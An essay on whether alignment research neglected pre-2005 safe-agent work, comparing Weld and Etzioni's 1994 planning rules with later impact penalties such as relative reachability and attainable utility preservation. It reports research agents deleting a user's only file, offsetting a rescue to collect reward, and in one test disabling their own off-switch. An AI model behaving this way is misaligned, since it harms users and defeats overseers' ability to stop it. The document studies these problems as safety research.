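# Did neglecting pre-2005 research on safe agents cost alignment research much?

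## The older research on safe agents and how neglecting it could be costly

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It became an organised field from about 2010 on, and many of its early papers dealt with agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on somebody's behalf. An agent may do damage while pursuing its goal, or continue when it should have asked a person. Mostly between about 1990 and 2005, researchers in planning, formal verification, multi-agent systems, medical software and reinforcement learning had already published methods for making agents avoid harm, obey constraints or hand control to people. Alignment researchers of the 2010s often worked on the same problems without building on this older safe-agent research.

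It is hard to tell how much neglecting the older work set alignment researchers back, because much of it concerns programs written by hand, rule by rule, while most of the agents that worry people now are trained neural networks.

### One task, three kinds of agent

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, by the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994), describes a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but its owner then finds that it deleted irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. For a minimal version of this case, suppose that the disk is 95% full and that one file, draft.tex, takes up 6% of it and exists nowhere else.

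Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given a complete symbolic description of the world and of every action's effects. The description consists of predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false in a given state, such as "draft.tex exists", "draft.tex is on tape" or "disk use is below 90%". For each action, a programmer writes down what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. The planner then searches for a chain of actions that makes the goal true. Here the shortest chain is a single step, deleting draft.tex. To prevent this, the designer adds a rule, written in the same vocabulary, never to delete a file that is not on tape. Before adding an action, the planner checks the action's listed effects against the rule. Deleting draft.tex now breaks the rule, so the planner must first add a step that copies the file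 to tape. If the machine has no tape drive, the planner finds no permissible plan and the disk stays full, which is what Weld and Etzioni wanted in that case.

A finite-state plan describes the same assistant as a diagram with a fixed number of boxes and arrows. The boxes might be "scan disk", "copy to tape", "delete" and "stop", and each arrow is labelled with the condition for moving from one box to the next. The safety rule is then that the only arrow into "delete" starts at "copy to tape" and requires that the copy succeeded. A person can check this by eye when there are four boxes. When there are thousands, a program can go through them all and either confirm the rule or return a route that breaks it. This is formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its model allows.

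A policy determines what an agent does in each situation, and a learned policy is produced by training, usually as a neural network. Suppose the trainers let a network practise on many thousands of simulated disks and reward it whenever use falls below 90%. The result is a very long list of numbers, which the network combines with a description of the disk to give a probability for each possible command. The designer cannot look up an entry that stands for "on tape", and there is no written plan to compare with a rule, so she cannot write her rule into the policy and has to apply it from outside. She can subtract reward each time the network deletes an uncopied file in simulation, which makes such deletions rarer in practice runs but does not prove that the network will avoid them on the next disk. She can also put a filter between the network and the disk to block any command that would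 delete a file that is not on tape. This works as long as she can state the rule in terms that the filter recognises, which she cannot do for "do not delete anything the owner would miss".

The planner's rule is only as good as its list of effects. This weakness is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Somebody who describes an action in logic has to state what it leaves alone as well as what it changes. A program cannot infer from logic alone that deleting draft.tex leaves the printer switched on, and with 100 actions and 1,000 predicates, a full description could need nearly 100,000 statements that a given action does not alter a given fact. Planning researchers commonly avoided this by assuming that whatever an action's description does not mention stays as it was, but then the description has to list every change. Weld and Etzioni required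 each action description to name every predicate that the action affects, including indirectly. In their example, an action that moves block A from block B to block C must record that A is no longer on B and also that the top of B is now clear. They found this requirement "unpalatable" but normal for planning work. If the programmer forgets that a second document draws its text from draft.tex, a planner with a rule against breaking documents will approve the deletion anyway. The user's order is incomplete in a similar way. She asks for one change without listing the thousands of things that ought to stay the same, so an agent can cause side effects, which are changes to the world that were not part of its goal.

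### The older literature by community

Planning researchers became interested in safety by considering orders like the one about the disk. Weld and Etzioni offered planners two kinds of rule, one for damage that an agent must never do and one for mess that it must clean up afterwards, but they said that their main aim was to draw attention to the problem. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. They borrowed their title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Around the same time, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, examined the same laws' implications for information technology.

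Asimov's name also appears in verification research. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon studied agents that revise their own finite-state plans while running, and looked for ways to re-prove that the plans satisfy critical rules after each revision, quickly enough for the agent to stay useful.

Multi-agent research started from a different problem, which was how programs written by different people could share one space. Shoham and Tennenholtz developed a theory of social laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and, at greater length, in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). Social laws are restrictions that designers set before any agent runs, such as a rule that robots keep to the right of a path. Every agent obeys them, and every programmer can rely on the other agents to do so. The approach was meant as a middle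 ground between having one programmer script every robot and having robots negotiate at each encounter.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1995 case study puts robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. If the robots cannot sense one another, a law that sends them all round the same snaking loop prevents every collision, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach an adjacent square. If each robot can see the squares around it, the designers can instead lay a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, give priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and add rules for moving within each block. These laws prevent collisions and deadlocks while leaving the robots enough freedom to plan nearly optimal paths. Deriving useful laws by computer for an arbitrary society is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows,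 though they also identified conditions under which a fast method exists. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that the theory assumes agents obey the law they receive, but obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

Medical software would advise on real patients, so safety was hard to postpone. John Fox and Subrata Das drew on work at a cancer research institute to write *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). Fox (2001) described the book in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, an announcement he sent to fellow researchers. Its central proposal, he wrote, is PROforma, a language based on formal logic in which developers specify what a decision-making agent will do. Fox and Das chose logic because it let them give some guarantee of quality, and they also discussed how autonomous agents should manage hazards.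 In *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), Hammond, Harris and colleagues, including Das, had already analysed the safety issues in an earlier prototype for cancer specialists and recommended combining formal and informal methods.

Some of the most practical advice from this group has little to do with logic. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, noted that software which works as its makers intended can still give bad clinical advice, for instance to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions. They wanted developers to begin with a systematic search for hazards, sort each application into one of four levels of risk, and scale their precautions to that level. For the riskier applications, developers would write a "safety case", a document that records each hazard, what the design does about it and why that should be enough. Some systems would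 also have "guardian" functions, which monitor the running program, flag odd decisions and can intervene. Fox and Thomson did not think any single method would suffice. Alignment researchers were not the first to pass over logic programming. In another version of his announcement, Fox reported that he and Das were surprised and disappointed at how little medical informatics and the software industry had adopted it.

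Other researchers asked how a program and a person should divide the work. In a mixed-initiative system, both work on the same task and either can take the next step. In designs for adjustable autonomy, the agent itself decides when to act alone and when to pass a decision to a person.

Reinforcement learning is the part of the older literature closest to present systems, because its agents learn. The agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, usually within a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Trial and error is dangerous when an error could, for example, make a boiler explode. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) therefore let the agent choose only among controllers that engineers had built beforehand using Lyapunov methods, a standard tool of control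 engineering. Engineers typically find a quantity, similar to energy, that the controller is certain to keep reducing, which shows that the system settles or stays within its proper range. Perkins and Barto designed their set of controllers so that every possible way of switching among them is safe. The agent can then use almost any learning algorithm to learn when to use each controller, and even a badly trained agent won't cause the kinds of harm the engineers designed against. The guarantee doesn't require inspecting what the agent has learned, but it does require engineers who understand the system being controlled.

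Several of these groups met in 2002 at a symposium of AAAI, the main American association for AI research. The proceedings, *Safe Learning Agents*, include papers on Lyapunov design, adjustable autonomy "for the real world", a driver's assistant that adapts to the car's occupant, and what monkeys see and don't do. One paper, *User-Agent Value Alignment*, appeared more than a decade before "value alignment" became a common name for the whole problem.

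### Three costs and a test

Neglect of all this could have cost alignment research something in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The most obvious harm neglect could do is duplicated effort, where people spend time reaching a result that was already in print and that they could have used as it stood. If somebody spent a year in 2016 on a proof that had been published in 1994, that year was wasted. Cases this clear are probably rare. More often, the later author arrives at an old idea independently and also generalizes it, applies it to a new setting, tests it, or brings it to an audience it never had. Some of that author's time may still be wasted, but not all of the work is.

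Neglecting the older research may also have delayed useful ideas or kept them out of alignment research entirely. This loss is harder to see because the field has no papers on an idea that never reached it. Someone who has never heard of safety cases or guardian functions may work on agents for years without inventing either. To show such a loss, one has to make it plausible that a good older idea would have worked on the newer systems and that somebody would have picked it up.

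Neglecting the older research could make alignment papers less credible to readers, even where that research would not have improved the results. A professor of AI planning in 2015 might open a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, recognise a problem from her graduate seminar under a new name, and find none of the seminar's reading in the references. She may well discount the rest of the paper. Citing the older work would have taken little effort, since Weld and Etzioni's paper, for example, is six pages long.

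For any pair of an older and a newer piece of work, three questions sort out most of this:

1. Was the older result usable as it stood?
2. Did the later version add anything?
3. Would knowing the older result have changed what researchers did next?

If the older result was usable and the later version added nothing, the effort was duplicated. If the older result had to be rebuilt before anyone could use it, and the later version did that, the neglect caused only a missing citation and perhaps a slow start. The third question matters most for judging how much the neglect hurt, but nobody can answer it by comparing two papers, because it is about what would have happened if later researchers had known the older work. The best evidence is indirect and comes from checking whether the later researchers who did know that work went on to do anything different from those who didn't. This comparison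 provides little evidence about credibility, which depends on what the professor thought and needs separate evidence.

### The transfer argument

One defence of the neglect is that results about hand-written symbolic agents rarely apply to learned policies. If this transfer argument is right, most of the possible harms from ignoring the older work are small.

Guarantees in the older work are conditional on the predicates describing the world correctly, the list of effects being complete, and the agent doing what its plan says. Weld and Etzioni explicitly assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects its description predicts. They ended by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information, which they called their most important open question.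 A learned policy operating on a real computer or street meets none of these conditions. A designer could train a second network to report whether the owner would miss a given file, and give its answers to a planner as a predicate. The planner's guarantee would then depend on the second network's accuracy, and nobody has a proof of that either.

The older research also concentrated on a part of the problem that has since become easy. Weld and Etzioni could assume that a designer writes the rule down and the planner applies it as written, so they worked on how to check for violations quickly. With a learned policy, checking a single command against a written rule takes almost no time. The hard part is getting the rule into the network and then finding out whether it is there. Apart from its machinery for planners, the 1994 paper offers only the advice that an agent should not wreck things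 on the way to its goal. Anyone who thinks about a disk-cleaning assistant for ten minutes will come up with that, so a researcher who rediscovered it in 2016 lost very little time by not knowing the paper.

A defender of the neglect could even cite some of the older researchers. Weld and Etzioni considered agents that react to their surroundings without working out an explicit plan. To make such agents safe, a designer would have to engineer the safe behaviour separately for each goal the agent might receive, and again for each user with a different notion of harm. A typical learned policy also lacks an explicit plan that a designer can read. One contribution to the 2002 symposium was titled *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* If the people who built these methods thought they were suited to agents made of explicit symbols, then researchers working on neural networks had little to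 gain from the old proceedings and could better use the time for experiments.

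## How much of the older work alignment researchers knew

Alignment researchers who neglected the older work may never have heard of it, may have known it and given it only a single citation, or may have known it well and still started from scratch. Reference lists show fairly reliably who built on a paper, because researchers nearly always cite an older paper when they use its method. They are much less reliable for finding out who had read it, since authors who are short of space leave out many papers they know. There is some better evidence for the early years of alignment research, because one of the field's organisers asked an older researcher about her work.

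### What MIRI knew in 2014

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Diana Spears for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he ran. MIRI, a Californian non-profit, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. Spears had published *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* under her earlier name, Gordon.

Muehlhauser had read some of Spears's work before he questioned her. He opened with a long quotation from her 2006 publication on verifying agents that learn, and asked her to explain part of the method. Later he asked what kind of code she verified, and whether it included planning algorithms or even machine learning, which is close to the question the transfer argument depends on. He also asked whether anyone had built on the work since 2006. Spears named groups at NASA's Ames Research Center, the research institute SRI International and the University of Southern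 California, and several smaller efforts, many of them in aerospace, but no alignment organisation. She thought safe adaptation was "low-hanging fruit", and said DARPA, the American military's research agency, and other funders had told her they wanted to pay for it.

So Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had read some of this literature, knew who was continuing it and had heard that money was available. MIRI still put most of its effort into the mathematics of idealised agents. It regarded verification as complementary to that work, but thought far fewer people were working on the theory. It's hard to attribute this choice to ignorance, even if one disagrees with it. However, Muehlhauser ran the institute and did not do its mathematics, and an interview on a website doesn't show that MIRI's mathematicians read Spears's proofs.

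The interview also shows how poorly information passed between the two groups. In 2008 and 2009 Spears sat on a panel, appointed by the president of AAAI, that considered the safety of increasingly autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had seen only an interim report from the panel and asked whether a final one was coming, but Spears had not heard of one.

The same circle offered a reading list in 2014. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task. The journal put the survey online in December 2014. MIRI had already announced a report version with more than 250 references and recommended it to both researchers and newcomers. The survey covers proposals for society, for external constraints on an AGI, and for making an AGI safe through its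 internal design. Spears and the planners had worked on external constraints and internal design for much weaker agents.

However, the survey is about risk from AGI, and Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning softbot is nowhere near AGI. A newcomer would have had to notice for herself that the two raise the same problem. People who define a literature by how powerful its machines are tend to treat papers about weak machines as outside it, even if those papers address the same problem.

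### One sentence in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sets out five research problems for people working on machine learning. The first is side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because this lets it clean faster. The paper's 170 references include Weld and Etzioni's paper (number 161).

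They clearly knew of the paper, then, but they did not mention it in the section on side effects, where it would have been most useful. They cite it near the end, under "Related Efforts", in one sentence that describes it as a proposal to look for ways of formalising Asimov's First Law and adds that it "focuses mainly on classical planning". In the section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues credit a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with an informal discussion of the problem. The post is called *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. They refer to classical AI in that section only in a footnote, which suggests that side effects are related to the frame problem.

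Their sentence about Weld and Etzioni is accurate, but I doubt anyone could guess from it that the paper is about an agent that breaks things while pursuing its goal. "Formalising Asimov's First Law" sounds like a project in machine ethics, so a reader interested in the vase problem would have had no reason to look up the paper.

Amodei and colleagues said they would review less prior work on side effects and reward hacking (scoring highly on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose) because less of it existed. They suggested that earlier researchers may have had little occasion to study either problem, since side effects are more likely in complex environments and an agent may need to be sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. This explanation is reasonable for reinforcement learning but less convincing for AI as a whole, because the agent in reference 161 could destroy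 its owner's documents with only a delete command and an incomplete order.

Most of the other older work is missing from the list. The list has nothing by Spears, nothing by Perkins and Barto on safe switching between controllers, and nothing on social laws, though Moshe Tennenholtz appears as co-author of a reinforcement learning algorithm. It also leaves out Eitan Altman's work on constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost, and Eric Horvitz's work on software that shares decisions with its user.

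The gaps in what Amodei and colleagues cite seem to follow the boundaries between disciplines more than the age of the work. They cite a 1923 paper on the statistics of agricultural experiments, econometrics from the 1950s and control theory from 1999.

They also set some neighbouring research aside, all for similar reasons. They called the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful", but said that such work had mostly not dealt with modern machine learning, where verification is often infeasible. They said nearly the same about MIRI's work, which they found more philosophical and little concerned with modern systems. The remark about classical planning is similar. In effect, they were already applying the transfer argument in 2016, when they decided what to read closely and what to mention.

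### The papers that followed

Two later papers on side effects leave out Weld and Etzioni. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and three colleagues, all at DeepMind, proposed rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Their first page describes an agent that is supposed to eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily, which is nearly the same as the 1994 softbot example. Only three of their 26 references date from before 2005. One is McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper on the frame problem, so they did go back to classical AI, but they did not cite the paper about agents deleting files that appeared 25 years later.

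Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward according to how much it changes the world. Their account of the research starts with Amodei and colleagues in 2016, then covers proposals made "since then". All but one of their 25 references date from 2009 or later. The exception is again the 1969 paper, and they credit the comparison with the frame problem to a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and others.

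Two papers are a small sample, and the first didn't particularly need to cover history. The omission is more telling in a review, because readers rely on reviews to learn where an idea came from. Both papers cite *Concrete Problems*, so their authors could have found Weld and Etzioni's paper in its reference list. Nobody can tell from the two papers' own reference lists whether they overlooked it or saw it and thought it irrelevant.

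### Planning researchers lost the thread too

Alignment researchers are harder to blame because planning researchers didn't keep the subject going themselves. The 1994 paper drew some response for a while, mostly from multi-agent research. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) answered it at a workshop on intelligent agents with *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*. The original then reappeared as Weld and Etzioni (2009), *The First Law of Robotics*, in the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*.

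Even these groups may not have followed one another closely. Spears told Muehlhauser that the first paper she knew of from Tambe's group on "Asimovian" adaptive agents appeared in 2006, five years after Tambe's reply to Weld and Etzioni. But she was listing work that built on her own, so she may have known the earlier paper and not counted it.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues wrote that incomplete objectives seemed to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". They presented their paper as introducing the problem to researchers in symbolic planning. Weld and Etzioni had introduced it to those researchers 28 years earlier at the same annual conference, AAAI, but the 2022 paper does not cite them.

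These are planning specialists who know the history of their subject. They cite planning research from 1975 and 1989, and they discuss recent work on social laws for planners, some of it co-written by Tennenholtz, so this part of the older literature had survived. Planning researchers had also raised the problem of side effects in 1994, but these specialists came to it through machine learning. They took their inspiration from papers on MDPs, including the one by Krakovna and colleagues. They also quote *Concrete Problems* twice and start their own definitions from one of its ideas, which Amodei and colleagues had called very naive.

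Klassen and colleagues offer a plausible reason why planning researchers had lost interest in side effects. People usually design a symbolic planning problem by hand for one task, and often leave out the symbols needed to represent side effects. For example, if a planner's model has no predicate for tape backups, it can't represent the loss when the only copy of a file is deleted. Researchers who test planners on such problems won't see the side effects that the same plans would cause on a real machine.

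### Why so little of it was used

Separate venues can't be the whole explanation, since Klassen and colleagues published at the same conference as Weld and Etzioni. Differences in training explain more of the pattern in *Concrete Problems*, which draws freely on statistics and control theory and hardly at all on planning. But they don't explain why people trained in planning also left out Weld and Etzioni's paper.

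Differences in vocabulary probably made the older work harder to find. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 abstract mentions harm, safety and Asimov, but not "side effect" or "impact", so a researcher who searched for those terms in 2018 could easily have missed the paper. Clarke, Spears, and Pynadath and Tambe put Asimov in their titles, which would not have suggested reinforcement learning. Vocabulary can't explain the choices Amodei and colleagues made, however, because they cited the 1994 paper.

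Research on side effects in planning had also largely stopped, so alignment researchers had little chance of coming across it. But Spears's interview, which MIRI published, mentions many people who were still working on her subject, the verification of adaptive systems. MIRI and Amodei and colleagues said they knew of this kind of work but thought other things were more promising or more relevant to modern systems, which better explains why they didn't pursue it.

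Later authors writing about side effects seem to have taken most of their history of the topic from *Concrete Problems*. The references in its section on side effects lead to Armstrong's 2012 post but not to Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper. Krakovna and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues don't cite the 2012 post either, but they do cite a 2017 paper on low-impact AI by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Armstrong had kept working on his idea and turned it into something later researchers could use and cite, and nobody in alignment research had done that for the 1994 paper.

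## Side effects in the planning rules of 1994 and in impact penalties after 2016

A researcher who looked up Weld and Etzioni's paper in 2016 would have found two exact definitions, a planning algorithm that applies them and a list of problems the paper doesn't solve. To show what she could have used, this section goes through their method in full and then applies one of the newer methods to the same job. The job is again to get the full disk below 90% without losing draft.tex, which exists nowhere else.

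### Two rules and four repairs

Weld and Etzioni called their rule against damage "dont-disturb". The designer supplies a condition C, for instance "f is on tape or f is still on the disk", where f can be any file. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action of its plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, after every action j and for every f:

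> if C is true of f in W₀, then C is true of f in Wⱼ.

The agent must avoid new violations of C but has no duty to make C true. Suppose a designer wants to keep all of Gore's files private, and everybody can already read one of them. The agent may leave that file as it is but must not expose another. Weld and Etzioni thought this difference critical because a designer will usually want several rules. Rules of the form "C must hold" can contradict one another, and no program can always detect when they do. Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent, since an agent in an otherwise unchanging world can satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

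Their rule against mess, "restore", applies only when the agent has finished. If G is the goal and Wₙ the state after the last action, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every f:

> if C is true of f in W₀, then either C is true of f in Wₙ or G implies that C is false of f.

Under a restore rule, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards, but it can leave them decompressed while it works. A dont-disturb rule overrides the user's order, so an agent that can only free space by destroying documents has to refuse. The user's order overrides a restore rule, so the agent will finish even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

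The planner works backwards from the goal and adds actions that achieve what later steps need. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule and works out under what condition, if any, the effect would break the rule. Deleting draft.tex has the effect that draft.tex is no longer on the disk. This breaks the rule if draft.tex isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

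- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage, and the planner may add it.
- Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner may add the action and make sure that the condition is false when the agent acts.
- Evade: the planner may add the action if it can arrange things so that the rule still holds afterwards.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

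The planner can't disavow the deletion, because draft.tex exists at the start, and it can't confront the deletion, because deleting a file removes the file under all conditions. To evade, it needs draft.tex to be on tape after the deletion. Deleting writes nothing to tape, so the planner adds a subgoal of having the copy on tape beforehand and meets it by adding a copying step. Without a tape drive, it can only refuse.

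These checks take little computation. Checking an action with e effects against a rule with c parts takes on the order of e × c comparisons, which is two in this example. Weld and Etzioni were less sure how much computation the whole search would take. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much further for a safe one, and sometimes it may never stop.

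The planner first finds a safe plan without considering mess. In a second phase, it checks what each action in the plan disturbs and adds cleanup goals. If it can't achieve one of these goals, it drops that goal and tries the next. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the first phase may choose a messy action when a clean one would have worked as well, and that the second phase doesn't change that choice. They could have let the planner go back and choose a different action, but it might then have had to search every possible plan. They hadn't met the problem in the cases they tried, and they thought this was because most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse.

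They left open how to tell an agent to be thrifty when a goal legitimately uses up resources, as making an omelette uses up eggs. They also considered agents that stop other people from doing harm or clean up after them, and found this mostly a bad idea. Such an agent doesn't know what the others are trying to do, so it may undo their work or tidy up before they have finished. It may also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working. They also guessed that users would find it extremely annoying.

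### From rules to penalties

Amodei and colleagues wanted to keep the cleaning robot from breaking the vase "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb", a requirement the planners had not set themselves. An office contains many things a robot can break, and a designer who has to list them will forget some.

The most influential suggestion about side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an "impact regularizer", or impact penalty, which gives the agent a preference for ways of doing its task that disturb little else. The paper called it very naive to measure impact as the distance between the present state and the starting state, because an agent with that penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. It suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. But passivity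 is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Any such penalty also depends on how the designer describes states, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also listed other approaches. An agent might learn a penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Or designers could penalise an agent's influence, so that it doesn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But the best-known measure of influence, called empowerment, gives odd results. Access to a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, and an agent penalised for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The paper tested none of these proposals, but it described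 a possible experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a space with vases, which are randomly rearranged each time.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) made the idea testable in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their agent receives its task reward minus β × d(s; s′), where d measures how far the current state s is from the baseline state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the measure separately, and that a bad choice of either gives the agent a reason to misbehave in a particular way.

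Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent whose baseline is the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the world can't return to that state once the sushi is eaten. They called this fault interference. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes this problem but causes another, which they called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

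A later version of their paper adds a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which avoids both problems. At each step, the agent compares what happens if it acts with what happens if it does nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. A simple version misses delayed damage, for example when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. To catch this, the agent has to simulate doing nothing from then on, both after taking the action and after skipping it.

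For the measure d they first considered how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. This doesn't work well, because one irreversible change already incurs the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. They proposed relative reachability instead:

> d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and x runs over all of them. In the simplest version, which assumes that the agent's actions have predictable results, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. In a discounted version, states that take longer to reach count for less, so the agent also gets a small penalty for reversible changes.

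The agent that combined stepwise inaction with relative reachability behaved well in all three main test worlds. The third contains a box that the shortest path pushes permanently into a corner. Penalties with badly chosen baselines were worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is ideal, agents with such baselines scored 0, while an agent without any penalty scored 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi. One reservation about the good results is that Krakovna and colleagues picked β separately for each world and penalty, using the score for the designer's true preferences. The agent never sees this score, but a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't have it to choose β with.

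Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised reachability. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, the auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best by Rᵢ. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

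> penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Comparing each action with ∅ in this way is called the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues then adopted. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, which is the penalty divided by a scaling term, usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designer cares about. If the agent breaks expensive factory equipment, it can no longer make many kinds of widget, so it becomes less able to achieve almost any goal that involves widgets, probably including the unknown correct one.

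Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random. They used 30 by default, but five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate into a corner in one world. They tested several kinds of agent in five gridworlds. The full version of AUP passed all five tests, reinforcement learning without a penalty passed two, and relative reachability with its original never-acted baseline passed three. Relative reachability failed the rescued-vase test and a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. It penalises only lost options, and an agent loses none by disabling the switch. AUP also penalises gained ability, so its agent left the switch alone.

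However, the full version plans with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues also attributed their better results to the choice of baseline and to penalising gains as well as losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same choices.

### The same disk under a penalty

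Relative reachability is simple enough to work out by hand for draft.tex. Suppose the file can be in four states: on disk only, on tape only, on both, or gone. The agent can copy it to tape, delete it from the disk, copy it back or erase the tape. From any of the first three states, the agent can reach all four. Once the file is gone, the agent can't bring it back.

Deleting draft.tex at once therefore loses three of the four states, so d is 3/4. Copying it before deleting it loses none. Nothing else changes the disk, so comparing with the starting state gives the same result as comparing with inaction. The agent receives a reward of 1 for getting below 90%, minus 0.1 for each action, and β is 1.

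| Plan | Reward minus action costs | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete draft.tex | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Copy to tape, then delete | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent makes the backup, as the 1994 planner did. It is a real advance on that planner because nobody gave it a rule about tapes or told it that documents matter.

Without the tape drive, two of the four states were never reachable, so deleting draft.tex loses only one, the state in which it is on the disk. The penalty falls to 1/4, the total for deletion is 0.65, and the agent destroys the only copy. To stop it, the designer would have to raise β above 3.6. Weld and Etzioni's planner does not delete the file, however large the reward is. The penalty is also lower without the drive, even though the loss is harder to avoid, because it counts lost options and there were fewer to lose.

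The agent also treats every file alike. If draft.tex were a worthless temporary file, the four states and the numbers would be the same, so the agent would still back it up. The rule about tapes has the same fault if it covers all files, but its designer can limit it to documents. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would restore some human judgment.

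### What the newer work added and what it dropped

The main thing impact penalties add to the 1994 rules is that nobody has to list the harms, although the agent's description of the world must still represent them. If that description leaves out a second document that depends on draft.tex, neither a rule nor a penalty will protect that document. With a penalty, the designer describes the world broadly, which is easier than thinking of each accident in advance. The agent can also learn from experience which actions make which states unreachable, whereas a 1994-style planner relies on a programmer to write this down.

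Penalties also allow trade-offs. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks states of the world by how good they are. They rejected this because the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case would have to examine every plan. They ended their paper by asking whether an agent could weigh harm against benefit with less computation. Reinforcement learning agents already look for the best policy, so a penalty in the reward seems to add little to the search, but the penalty itself can be hard to compute. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues said was not feasible for anything more complex than a gridworld.

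Krakovna and colleagues also used the omelette example, arguing that a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking any egg, while an agent with a penalty can break eggs if the reward is large enough. This only partly answers Weld and Etzioni's question about how many. Suppose there are several whole eggs, and the agent can break any of them but mend none. After it breaks k eggs, it can reach only a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the states it could reach before, so the relative reachability penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first egg adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, and the penalty for a hundred eggs is just under twice the penalty for one. Relative reachability does distinguish between one egg and a hundred, as its inventors wanted, but it gives an agent little reason to spare more eggs after it has broken the first few.

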